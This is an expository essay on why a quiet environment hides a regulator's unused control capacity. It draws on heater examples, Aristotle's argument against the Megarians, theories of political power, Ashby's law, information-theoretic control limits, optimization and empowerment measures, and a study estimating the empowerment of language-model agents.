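# Latent and exercised regulatory capacity: why a quiet environment hides how much a system can control

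## What it means to have control capacity that is not being used

A regulator is a system, or part of one, that keeps some quantity on target by countering whatever would push it away. Examples include a heater with a thermostat, the reflexes that keep blood pressure steady, and the operators who match a power grid's supply to its load. How much a regulator does depends on how much there is to counter. When there is little, a strong regulator and a weak one do the same small amount of work, so it is hard to tell them apart by watching. Engineers face this problem with standby generators, biologists with organs that rarely work near their limits, political scientists with governments that nobody challenges, and people who test AI models with systems that have only ever had easy tasks. An observer can mistake the work a system has done for the most it could do, or credit an idle system with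 a strength that nobody has tested.

### Two heaters

Take a house that loses 0.2 kilowatts (kW) of heat for every degree that it is warmer than the air outside. The owner wants it at 20 °C. The indoor temperature is then the controlled variable, the quantity that the regulator keeps on target. The cold outside is the disturbance, the influence that would push the house off target if nothing countered it. And the demand is the amount of countering action that the disturbance calls for, which here is an amount of heat:

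demand = 0.2 kW × (20 − outside temperature)

The heating demand is 0.2 kW when it is 19 °C outside and 1.0 kW when it is 15 °C. If the outside temperature stays in that range for a whole season, a heater with a maximum output of 1.2 kW and one with a maximum of 12 kW both meet the demand every day. Their logs are identical, with the house at 20 °C and the same energy consumption. On a night of −10 °C, the demand rises to 6 kW. The large heater supplies it, but the small one, at full power, can keep the house only 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6 degrees warmer than the outside air, so the house cools to −4 °C.

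| | Small heater | Large heater |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest output | 1.2 kW | 12 kW |
| Output in the mild season | 0.2 to 1.0 kW | 0.2 to 1.0 kW |
| Coldest weather in which it holds 20 °C | 14 °C | −40 °C |
| Indoor temperature at −10 °C outside | −4 °C | 20 °C |

The third row gives each heater's range, the largest disturbance it can counter before it fails. Range is easy to confuse with gain, which is how strongly a regulator responds to a small error. If someone opens a door, the room cools from 20 °C to 19.9 °C, and the thermostat raises the output by 0.1 kW, the gain is 1 kW per degree. Both heaters can have that gain. Their logs match only if they do, and if the temperature drops are too small to use up the 0.2 kW that the small heater has to spare on a 15 °C day. A mild season contains many small errors, so an observer can learn a good deal about gain from it, but can learn only that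 the range extends at least to 15 °C.

Latent capacity is the range of disturbances that a regulator could counter, whether or not they ever occur. Exercised capacity is the part of that range that it has used over some period. Both can be measured in degrees of cold or in kilowatts, though some control theorists prefer bits, the unit of information. Both heaters exercised 1.0 kilowatt, which was 83% of the small heater's capacity and about 8% of the large one's. Nobody could calculate either percentage from the log alone, because it does not record the heaters' capacities.

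An environment is quiet when its disturbances are too few, too small or too uniform to take the regulator near its limit, so quietness depends on the regulator. The mild season was extremely quiet for the large heater but only just quiet for the small one, which would have failed in a single chilly week.

### No demand, no motive, no ability

Suppose a heater gives no heat for a week. It may have been 20 °C outside, so there was no demand. It may have been freezing, but the owner had gone away and switched the thermostat off. Or it may have been freezing with the thermostat set to 20 °C, but the heating element had burnt out. In the second case the owner had no motive to run the heater, and in the third the heater had lost the ability to produce heat. The output log shows only zeros in all three cases, but an observer who also has the outside temperature and the thermostat setting can quickly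 tell them apart.

The unused capacity of people and institutions is harder to judge, because nobody can read off their settings. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, a sociologist's study of political power, follows Aristotle and the modern philosopher Anthony Kenny in calling most human abilities "two-way powers", which an agent may choose not to exercise even with everything needed to do so. Kenny gives an exception, since people who hear a language they know can't decide not to understand it. A working heater with its thermostat at 20 °C can't choose to stay off, so a single frosty night is enough to show what it can do. But when an agent with a two-way power does nothing under heavy demand, it may be refusing to act rather than unable to.

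Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, provides examples of missing, unused and exercised capacity. Lukes lectured on it the following month, and the American Social Science Research Council published the text (SSRC, 2005). Engineers had built the city's levees for a quickly receding Category 3 hurricane, and Katrina was reported at the time to have reached Louisiana as a Category 4. The levees' inability to withstand such a storm made no visible difference in years without one. Roughly 100,000 residents also had no transport of their own, which mattered far less while the city was working normally. Federal officials, however, had capacity they did not use. They debated for two days whether the president should take control of the relief effort from the state's governor, and an assistant secretary of defense said afterwards that they could physically have moved combat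 troops into the city without the governor's consent. They held back because they had constitutional objections and feared the political fallout. A sheriff in Michigan, by contrast, ignored his own governor's plea to wait for formal requests and sent supplies and a rescue team.

Lukes says that whether the federal government lacked the power to act or the will is partly a matter of judgment. Observers who share the officials' scruples will be inclined to say that the officials could not act, and those who don't will say that they chose not to. This seems right, but it makes the distinction harder to apply to agents. Having no reason to act is clearly different from being unable to act for a heater, but for an agent the difference depends on what the observer is willing to count as a real option.

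### The builder who is not building

All of this assumes that a system can have a capacity it is not currently using. The Megarians, followers of Euclides of Megara, seem to have denied this. Aristotle reports in *Metaphysics* (book IX, chapter 3) that they thought a thing can act only when it is acting, so a man who is not building cannot build. By the same reasoning, on a 17 °C day both heaters can give only 0.6 kW, and they do not differ in capacity until the frost arrives.

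Aristotle tries to show, with three arguments, that the Megarian view is absurd. The first concerns skills. A man gets the art of building by learning it, and loses it by forgetting, by some accident or through the passage of time. If the Megarians are right, he also loses it whenever he puts down his tools. Yet he can pick them up and build again straight away without new lessons, so the Megarians must explain how he got the art back. The second concerns perception. If nothing has a power that is not in use, then nothing is hot or sweet unless someone is perceiving it, and a person with healthy eyes goes blind many times a day. The third concerns change. If what is not happening cannot happen, then whoever is sitting can never stand up.

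The argument from change is probably the easiest to resist. A Megarian could say that the sitter lacks the power to rise while he sits and acquires it at the instant he rises, so nobody is stuck. But the argument from skills is then harder to answer. If the builder and a man who never learned the trade are both asleep, only the builder can put up a wall in the morning. If neither had the power overnight, nothing about the two men as they slept explains the difference. The same reasoning applies to the heaters, where no psychology is involved. They perform differently on the frosty night because their heating elements differ in size, and the elements differed just as much in May.

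Aristotle's argument shows that unused capacity exists, but it does not show who has it. He can say that his builder kept the art while idle because the example includes the facts that the man learned it and later builds again. If we knew neither fact, the argument would give us no reason to think that an idle man could build.

The Megarians have modern defenders, whose work Steinkrüger and Duncombe (2024) discuss in detail in *The Megaric Possibility Paradox*. One defence, from Nicolai Hartmann in 1938 and Jonathan Beere in 2009, is that a thing cannot do something while any condition for doing it is missing. On this view, a stick at the bottom of the sea cannot burn because it is under water. If it is brought ashore, it still cannot burn without a fire, and the fire must also be close enough. Some condition is missing until the stick is actually alight. Similarly, an idle builder keeps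 his art, but he cannot build while he lacks any of the things he needs, such as a site, materials, a contract or the decision to begin.

In one legitimate sense of "can", neither a large heater nor a small one can put out 6 kW on a mild day, because both lack something they need to do so. The large heater lacks only cold weather, while the small one also lacks a big enough element. In cold weather, the large heater would therefore reach 6 kW and the small one would not. The word "capacity" is meant to mark this difference, which is what someone preparing for winter would want to know.

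Stephen Makin offers a different defence, which rests on two premises. The first is that the present is fixed (if I am sitting now, it is too late for me to be standing now). The second is that every capacity is a capacity to do something at a particular time, and that one has it only at that time. Steinkrüger and Duncombe object that the first premise, as Makin states it, covers all times, so that nothing could ever do anything other than what it does. They find the second implausible because a person uses the same capacity to eat at lunch and at dinner. This second objection seems fair, since a heater also uses the same capacity on different days.

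They themselves suggest that the Megarians never held the view as a doctrine and were posing a puzzle. Socrates can of course move his hand now, but he is not moving it. If he were to move it now, he would be both moving it and not moving it, which is impossible. They think the puzzle targets Aristotle's own test for capability, on which a thing can do something if nothing impossible follows from supposing that it does it. The test doesn't specify how much of the actual situation one may change when supposing this. If nothing may change, only what is happening is possible, whereas if anything may change, everything that doesn't contradict itself is possible.

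Both errors about idle systems come from misjudging what to change and what to hold fixed. For the heaters, we can sensibly change the weather and let the thermostat respond, while keeping the house, the wiring and the elements as they are. If we keep the weather fixed too, we find no capacity beyond today's 0.6 kW, and if we also imagine a larger element in the small heater, we find that it too can keep out a frost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same distinctions with the sentence "She can understand French", which may report a competence, a mere potentiality (she could if she took classes), or an opportunity (she can now that she is awake). Latent capacity corresponds to the competence, which a French speaker still has while asleep and someone who has yet to take classes lacks.

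### Use, resources and power

Political scientists have long had their own version of this dispute, in which two mistakes are known as the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy. The exercise fallacy reduces a power to its exercise, as did Hume, who thought the distinction between the two "wholly frivolous". The vehicle fallacy reduces a power to what Kenny calls its vehicle, the thing that produces the effect when the power operates. Descartes did this when he tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Kenny described both mistakes in 1975 as ways of explaining a power away, and Peter Morriss, in his philosophical study of power, and Lukes applied the point to politics.

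To commit the exercise fallacy is to equate power with its use. The standard example is the political scientist Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. As Lukes (2012) tells it in an encyclopedia entry, Dahl wanted to know whether a ruling elite ran the city, so he checked whether the supposed elite regularly got its way on disputed issues. It didn't. Different groups won on different issues, and Dahl concluded that there was no power elite. The method measures who won the fights that took place. It can't measure what anyone would have done in the fights that never started, and for the heaters the equivalent would be to rate both at 1.0 kW. (The mistake is easy to make. Lukes admits that his own original account of power dealt entirely with its exercise.)

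Instead of counting wins, we should use Lukes's distinction between what an agent can bring about in present circumstances and what it can bring about across many different ones. The first kind of ability is greatest when the agent faces the fewest obstacles, while the second increases with the number of obstacles the agent could overcome. In the mild season, both heaters are flawless by the first measure, but one has ten times the ability of the other by the second.

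The political theorist Brian Barry similarly distinguished power from luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) summarizes his view: an actor's power is the amount of opposition it can overcome, while its luck is the probability of getting what it wants without trying. In this sense, a house with a broken heater is lucky if it is at its target temperature only because the day is 20 °C. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will more often like how things turn out, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's approach, applies it to capitalists, who may get what they want from governments without doing anything, because of how the society works. He says they are also powerful only if they could respond when someone challenged their interests.

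Lukes and Haglund strongly object to calling this kind of advantage luck. They argue that an advantage that turns up systematically is not luck in any ordinary sense, and that business constrains politicians just by carrying on as usual. They have a point about the word, and about cases in which an agent's strength is what keeps challengers away. But neither objection affects Dowding's test, which is whether a group could defend its position if challenged, because a group can have its way unopposed for decades whether or not it could.

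The vehicle fallacy is the opposite mistake of equating power with the resources behind it, such as wealth, weapons or status. Lukes's examples are Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States had military superiority but could not turn it into control. The owner of the house makes the same mistake by reading "12 kW" on the heater's label and assuming the house will stay warm in January. If the wiring can carry only 3 kW, the heater can keep the house only 15 degrees warmer than the air outside, so on the −10 °C night the indoor temperature settles at 5 °C.

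Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if resources are measured relationally. His example is money, whose power depends on how it is distributed. A thousand dollars wins an auction if the other bidders have five hundred each, but is useless if they have ten thousand. He concludes that strategy is part of the concept of power, because what someone can do with their resources depends on what other people have and how they will use it.

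For simple systems he is surely right. The figures in the table above can be calculated without waiting for a frost, by dividing each heater's output by the rate at which the house loses heat. This is what it means to measure a resource relationally. The label on a heater gives its output correctly, but the margin also depends on the house. In a draughty house that loses 1 kW per degree, the same division gives the 12 kW heater a margin of 12 degrees and an indoor temperature of 2 °C on the cold night.

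It is hard to know whether one has accounted for all the relations. The owner who divided 12 by 0.2 also measured relationally, but forgot the wiring and was off by 15 degrees. With armies and governments, there are many more relations to overlook, and they change. In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge argues that access to resources does not identify a stable causal capacity, meaning one that has its characteristic effect in a wide range of cases without depending on peculiar social conditions. Menge makes the same objection to theories that ground power in force or in collective acceptance. Pansardi, replying to a later edition of Dowding's book on rational choice and political power, holds that talking about resources does not remove the need for a concept of power.

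The sociologist Bruno Latour recommended dropping the concept altogether, which goes further than Dowding, but the concept is useful for prediction. The worry behind his recommendation is an old one. In Molière's comedy, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", and saying that a heater holds off the frost because it has the capacity to do so is no better as an explanation. But Morriss points out that people also want to know about powers for practical reasons, to predict what others could do for them or to them. Someone who knows that one heater has a capacity of 1.2 kW and the other 12 kW can predict −4 °C in one house and 20 °C in the other, which nobody could predict from the log of the mild season.

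The large heater clearly has more capacity than the small one, because it can do everything the small one can and more. Lukes notes that most comparisons of power are not like this, because the two agents can affect different things. For example, a heater and an air conditioner can each counter disturbances that the other can't, so which one is the stronger regulator depends on how much heat waves matter compared with frosts.

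Lukes thinks that whether an agent could bring about an outcome is a clear question with a fallible answer, because until the agent succeeds, we can only conjecture about what would happen if some things changed and others stayed the same. Dowding strengthens the conjecture by studying the resources and the relations between them. The obvious alternative is to create the conditions and observe what happens. Dowding acknowledges in a note that for sugar, presumably the standard example of a lump that would dissolve in water, a demonstration may well be easier than a theoretical argument, but he adds that this isn't true of every case in the sciences.

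## What theories of regulation say about a system with little to regulate

Even before anyone tests a system with a disturbance such as a frost, theory can determine how much an uneventful record could reveal about its capacity. Researchers have measured regulation in several ways, usually in bits. Some measures count what a regulator does in response to the disturbances that occur, so their values fall when there is little to respond to. Others count what it would do under disturbances that may never come. These are closer to measuring latent capacity, but they require someone to choose the disturbances.

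### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), treated regulation as a game in a passage of his 1956 textbook that *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reproduces. One player, D, picks a disturbance. The other, R, sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby starts with a table on which R can always win, and calls R's position there "peculiarly favourable". R's success has a limit only if the table gives two different outcomes whenever R makes the same response to two different disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, derives the law from this condition.

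Suppose that 64 disturbances are possible and R has 8 responses. However R plays, it must use at least one response for 8 or more of the disturbances, and these then lead to at least 8 different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities "variety". In bits, 2 equally likely possibilities have a variety of 1, 8 have a variety of 3, and 64 have a variety of 6, so the division becomes a subtraction:

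least variety of outcomes = variety of disturbances − variety of responses

(If the responses have more variety than the disturbances, the least variety is zero.)

Suppose a regulator has to keep a dial at 0. A disturbance turns the dial up by 0 to 63 notches, and the regulator then turns it back. A regulator with 2 responses can turn it back by 0 or 1 notch, one with 8 responses by 0 to 7 notches, and one with 64 by 0 to 63. If all 64 disturbances are equally likely, the dial's position has 6 bits of uncertainty before the regulator acts. The regulator with 2 responses can at best bring the dial to one of the 32 even numbers, which removes 1 bit. The one with 8 can always bring it to a multiple of 8, which removes 3 bits, and the one with 64 can always bring it to 0, which removes all 6. But if the disturbance never turns the dial by more than 1 notch, all three regulators can return it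 to 0 every time.

| Responses | Bits removed, 64 disturbances | Bits removed, 8 disturbances | Bits removed, 2 disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 64 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The variety a regulator removes is the variety that arrives minus the variety that remains. What remains can't be less than zero, so a regulator can't remove more variety than arrives. By Ashby's law, it also can't remove more than the variety of its own responses. The most it can remove is the smaller of these two amounts, which in the last column of the table is the variety that arrives from the environment. Someone who sees a regulator remove 1 bit can infer that it has at least 2 responses, but not whether it has 8 or 64.

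Low variety is not quite the same as quiet, however. Suppose the only two disturbances are 0 notches and 32 notches. That is still 1 bit, but only the regulator with 64 responses can bring the dial to the same place both times. A climate where it is always either 15 °C or −10 °C also has 1 bit of variety, and it would show the difference between the two heaters on the first cold night. A mild season that ranges from 15 °C to 19 °C would never show that difference, though it has 401 possible temperatures if we measure to a hundredth of a degree, which is up to 8.6 bits. The number of possible disturbances limits what a regulator can have done, but what a record reveals about capacity also depends on which disturbances occurred.

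The full law has another term, for buffering. Thick walls smooth out the weather without any help from the heater, and the encyclopedia entry subtracts this passive reduction, K, as well:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − K

Buffering undermines even the inference that a regulator has at least 2 responses if 1 bit of variation has been removed. In a heated house, the walls may have removed that bit, so the heater could be broken.

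Counting responses can also make a system look too weak. *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects an often-quoted stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements. It still copes with many kinds of danger, because moving at random usually gets it away from all of them. The same response to different disturbances leads to the same good outcome, so the table does not meet Ashby's condition.

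In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991, a reprint of a 1958 paper), Ashby connects the law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a noisy message. A quiet environment is like a line with almost no noise, where a wide correction channel and a narrow one fix the same few errors.

### What the controller knows

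Ashby's R sees each disturbance perfectly, but real regulators have sensors that make mistakes. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd brought the sensor into the calculation. They distinguish open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system (a hand brake works this way), from closed-loop control, which uses a measurement. Their yardstick is entropy, the uncertainty about the system's state in bits, and a controller does well if it reduces it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

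entropy removed by closed-loop control ≤ most that open-loop control can remove + information the controller has about the state

Each bit that the controller measures therefore buys at most one extra bit of order.

In their simplest example, a switch is at 0 or 1, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty about the switch's position, because flipping the switch leaves its position just as uncertain. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the switch only when it is at 1, so it always ends at 0. If both positions were equally likely, the sensor provides 1 bit of information and the controller removes 1 bit of uncertainty, the most the bound allows.

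Now suppose the switch is at 1 only one time in 100. The uncertainty is then about 0.08 bits, and the information term can't be larger than that, because a controller can't learn more about the switch than there is to know. The term has shrunk to about a twelfth of its size, even though the sensor and the controller are as good as before.

The open-loop term doesn't shrink in this way. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define it as the largest reduction in uncertainty that open-loop control could achieve over all starting distributions. A spring that closes a door from any position has a large open-loop term even in a house where nobody opens the door. Like latent capacity, the term is a property of the equipment, but an observer in the quiet house can't measure it because there is almost no uncertainty about the door's position for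 the spring to remove.

A quiet environment can even make a useful controller look harmful. If the switch's controller has a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the switch ends at 1 exactly when the sensor errs, so it is in the wrong position 10% of the time whatever the starting odds. The controller therefore lowers the error rate from 50% to 10% when the starting odds are even, but raises it from 1% to 10% when the switch starts at 1 only 1% of the time.

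Touchette and Lloyd find the same pattern for a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the error it measures. Suppose a thermostat's sensor is typically off by 0.5 °C and the controller corrects the full error it reads. The room is then left with the sensor's error. If the room would otherwise drift by a typical 2 °C, the controller removes 2 bits of uncertainty, but if it would drift by only 0.25 °C, the controller adds 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd's remedy is to correct only a fraction of the measured error, which their formula puts at 0.94 for the room with large drifts and 0.2 for the room with small ones. An observer can therefore safely infer gain from a mild season, as in the example of the two heaters, only if the gain is fixed. A well-tuned regulator may respond weakly in quiet conditions because a weak response is the right one there.

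Some systems are never quiet, because they generate their own disturbances. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system, in which small differences grow at every step, and switched on a feedback controller at step 50. The system stayed close to its target until they switched the controller off at step 150, when it immediately became unstable again. The record for those 100 steps is nearly flat, but the controller needed new information at every step to keep the system near its target. A flat record of the controlled variable therefore doesn't show whether the demand on the controller was heavy or absent.

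### Optimization in bits

So far, any reduction in uncertainty has counted as success, even if it reliably leads to something terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, wanted a measure of how well a process gets what it prefers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by preference and asks how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been if nothing had been optimizing:

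optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least this well)

Each halving of the default probability adds one bit.

A robot that always succeeds in tidying a room scores 11 bits if the room would have been tidy without it only 1 time in 2,048, since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11. In a house where the room would have been tidy half the time anyway, the same robot scores 1 bit. Its score is 10 bits lower only because the house is neater. In a house where the room would always be tidy anyway, the robot scores zero, which is also what a robot with a flat battery would score there.

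One objection is that the score depends too much on the environment. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and very hard to get in a desert, so the same person scores differently in the two places. The score can also be far too high. If one button brings about the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco, pressing the first scores vastly more bits, even though both take the same effort to press and most of the credit belongs to whoever built the first button.

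Another objection is that default probabilities are somebody's beliefs, and a fact about a robot shouldn't depend on what an observer knows. The probability in the formula is about the room without the robot, so the score doesn't vanish when an observer understands the robot completely and is certain that the room will end up tidy. Learning more about the robot doesn't change that probability, and learning that the room would otherwise have stayed messy raises the score. Anyone uneasy about imagined worlds can set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it, and record what happens each time.

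This answers the complaint about observers well, provided that someone leaves several thousand rooms alone to estimate a chance of 1 in 2,048. It helps much less with the problem of the environment, because the experimenter still has to decide which rooms to set up. An experimenter who works only in neat houses will get an accurate measurement of only 1 bit.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the measure also depends heavily on a preference ordering. After any random-looking sequence of 30 coin flips, one can suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit the mind with 30 bits. He answers that the supposed preferences are justified only if they help predict further events. A commenter on the post raised a related problem. If we know that any optimizer at work would have scored at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that there is no optimizer, even though such a result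 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

### An attempt to do better

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another, so it can give a higher score to a regulator that does worse on average. Suppose that three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4. A steady regulator always gets the 3, while an erratic one gets the 4 half the time and the 0 otherwise. The steady regulator gets an average value of 3 and the erratic one gets 2, but the steady one scores 0.58 bits and the erratic one averages 0.79.

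The example comes from *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), which looks for a measure that takes the sizes of the differences into account. It starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and sets six formal requirements for the score. The score should change continuously. It should stay the same if we multiply every utility by a positive number or add a constant to all of them, since neither changes what an agent would choose. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) at its default value, and it should rise whenever expected utility rises. The score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its outcomes, weighted by probability.

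They proved that the only measures that satisfy all six requirements are versions of expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and then rescaled. One example is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This disappointed them, because they had hoped for something as new and useful as Shannon's measure of information. Their seventh requirement was that the measure be interesting and not weird. Whether a measure is interesting can't be proved formally, so they treat the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven.

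For idle regulators, the requirement of a zero score matters more than the theorem. Any measure that meets this requirement must give even a strong regulator zero in a world where nothing would have gone wrong. Adding utilities still leaves the tidying robot with a lower score in the neat house. If a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0, the formula in the example gives the robot 0.9995 in the messy house and 0.5 in the neat one.

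MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest dropping the averaging requirement and report a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that does so. Garrabrant measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce a result at least as good as the actual one. An action that changes the world drastically for a small benefit then gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough. The idea is attractive, but it still measures change from a default, so a regulator with nothing to do still scores zero.

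### Basins of attraction

A different approach is to include disturbances in the definition. Under one such definition, an optimizing system tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. A program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess is an optimizing system, because it will still reach the right answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. Billiard balls rolling around a table are not an optimizing system, because they come to rest in a different arrangement if someone moves one of them.

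A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom by itself. A robot added to make sure the ball gets there has nothing to do, and it scores zero by Yudkowsky's measure when the unassisted ball is the default. But if someone builds a barrier across the slope, an unassisted ball stops there, while a capable robot lifts the ball over. The definition counts the valley with the robot as more robust even before the barrier is built, because robustness covers what would happen under disturbances that haven't occurred. The set of disturbances from which a system would recover is close to its latent capacity.

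This is hard to quantify. The robot makes the valley robust to barriers but also adds weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory might disable it or make it send the ball uphill. Which valley is more robust overall depends on how much barriers and memory errors matter. The size of the basin also depends on how we describe the system. By adding dummy variables that reset to zero at each step, we can make the basin as large as we like while the target stays the same size. Even a metal bar has a large basin, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern.

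Like Aristotle's argument about the idle builder, the definition also doesn't help anyone find out which systems have the capacity.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent could influence what it later senses. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

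To define it, we think of the agent's actions as messages sent into a channel and its later sensor readings as the messages that come out. How much information gets through depends partly on how the agent chooses its actions. If it always does the same thing, no information gets through, because the readings can't tell anyone which action it took. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the most information that could get through if the agent chose its actions in the best way for this purpose:

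empowerment = maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of the information shared between actions and later sensor readings

Empowerment measures latent capacity because it is defined as a maximum. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent need not do any of the things the calculation considers. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about people, using the maximization to score a situation and not to predict what anyone will do in it.

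When each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In a maze where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, there are 25 possible sequences of two actions. In the open, these lead to 13 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is 3.7 bits. At the end of a straight dead-end corridor, they lead to only 3, so it is 1.6 bits. The agent's empowerment at a given square depends on where it could go from there, so it is the same whether the agent then moves or stays put.

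The two heaters differ on this measure even in May. If someone can set the output freely and reads the indoor temperature in whole degrees once it has settled, the small heater can produce 7 different readings, from 0 to 6 degrees above the outside temperature, which gives it an empowerment of 2.8 bits. The large one can produce 61, which gives it 5.9 bits. But the difference depends on the sensor. If it is 15 °C outside and the sensor records only whether the house has reached 20 °C, each heater can produce both readings, so both have 1 bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the choice of sensor in its formula, where the "sensor" picks out the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control.

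Empowerment differs somewhat from regulatory capacity. A heater that can produce 61 temperatures won't prevent frost if it can't detect the cold. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition is open-loop, with the whole sequence of actions fixed in advance, while a regulator works by reacting. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes an extension by Philippe Capdepuy to agents that respond to what they observe. Salge and colleagues report that he found an example in which feedback increases empowerment, but they expected the difference to be small in most settings. For regulators it may well be large, since all the control in Touchette and Lloyd's switch example comes from feedback.

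Empowerment is also harder to measure than to define. Salge and colleagues say that one has to intervene on the actions to find out what they cause, and can't just use the actions the agent happened to take. Even with a perfect model of the environment, exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes. With five actions, there are 25 sequences of two steps but almost 10 million of ten.

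Salge and colleagues also expect evolution to cut back abilities that an organism doesn't use, such as the eyesight of fish that live in permanent darkness, because processing information takes energy. If they are right, unused capacity in living things will often be small unless it takes little energy to keep or the organism sometimes needs it.

### Empowerment in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied the idea to AI agents that act through text, for example by browsing websites. They measure "effective empowerment", the information that an agent's actions carry about later states when the agent chooses actions in its usual way, rather than in the way that would maximize that information. Despite its name, effective empowerment measures exercised influence, so an agent that could do a great deal but doesn't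 will score low.

To estimate it, they collect records of many runs and train a neural network to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one, with and without the agent's action as an input. The more the action improves these scores, the more influence it had. The network treats different descriptions of the same situation as similar, whereas a simple count would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and a paraphrase of it as separate states.

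In two simple games, they could also calculate the true maximum. One was a small grid with 4 to 7 boxes in the way, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, with 3 to 5 disks. As the games got harder, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, and so did their rewards. This is a rare comparison of latent and exercised influence in the same units, but the maximum is what the rules of the game permit, and these particular agents may not have been able to reach it.

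The agents did better or worse depending on the prompt. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Anyone who saw the agents only without that instruction would have badly underestimated what they could do.

The results from more realistic tasks are mixed. Song and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Effective empowerment tracked reward closely in three of the four types of task, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. It had no clear relationship with reward in the fourth, online shopping. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could navigate the shop easily but were limited by their reasoning about prices. Across all four types, the correlation was only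 0.39.

In some of the failures, the score overrated weak agents. A Qwen model did badly on tasks set in a copy of Reddit but had a fairly high score, because in 40% of its runs it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. In a set of customer-service tasks where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest models scored highest because they kept inventing invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. These commands affected what the models saw next but did nothing to help customers.

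The measure did better at picking out moments when an agent gained new options. Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration page, so that an agent had to find them first. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 runs, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score is an estimation error. An agent that has just logged in may not have used its access yet, so a jump like this could be an early sign of capacity it will use later.

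### Who chooses the disturbances

Song and colleagues call effective empowerment "goal-agnostic" because calculating it doesn't require specifying any tasks. But to connect it with capability, they rely on a theorem that assumes rewards are spread uniformly over all the environment's states. That assumption is itself a choice of goals, and an odd one for a customer-service agent, because it means that reaching an error message is worth as much as reaching a refund.

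Each of the other measures requires a similar choice. Ashby's law needs a list of disturbances and a decision about which outcomes count as different. Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking and a default, and the basin of attraction needs a set of variables that may be disturbed. Empowerment needs a choice of actions, sensor and number of steps.

Comparing regulators requires choosing a limited list of disturbances, because every finite regulator falls short of an unlimited list by an unlimited amount. The encyclopedia entry on Ashby's law argues that a system could face an unlimited variety of disturbances and should therefore have as much variety of its own as possible. This is reasonable advice to a designer if adding variety takes few resources.

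With a finite list, the choice of disturbances can reverse the ranking of two regulators, as it can for a heater and an air conditioner. In the dial example, one regulator might be able to turn the dial back by any number of notches from 0 to 7, and another only by 0 or 32. If the disturbances are 0 to 7 notches, the first regulator removes 3 bits and the second removes none. If they are 0 and 32 notches, the first removes none and the second removes 1 bit. For a heater, the list can come from decades of weather records, which neither the manufacturer nor the owner can influence much. Where there are no such records, whoever draws up the list can strongly influence which regulator looks stronger, and they have a conflict of interest if they also sell one.

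## What can be learned by watching a regulator without disturbing it

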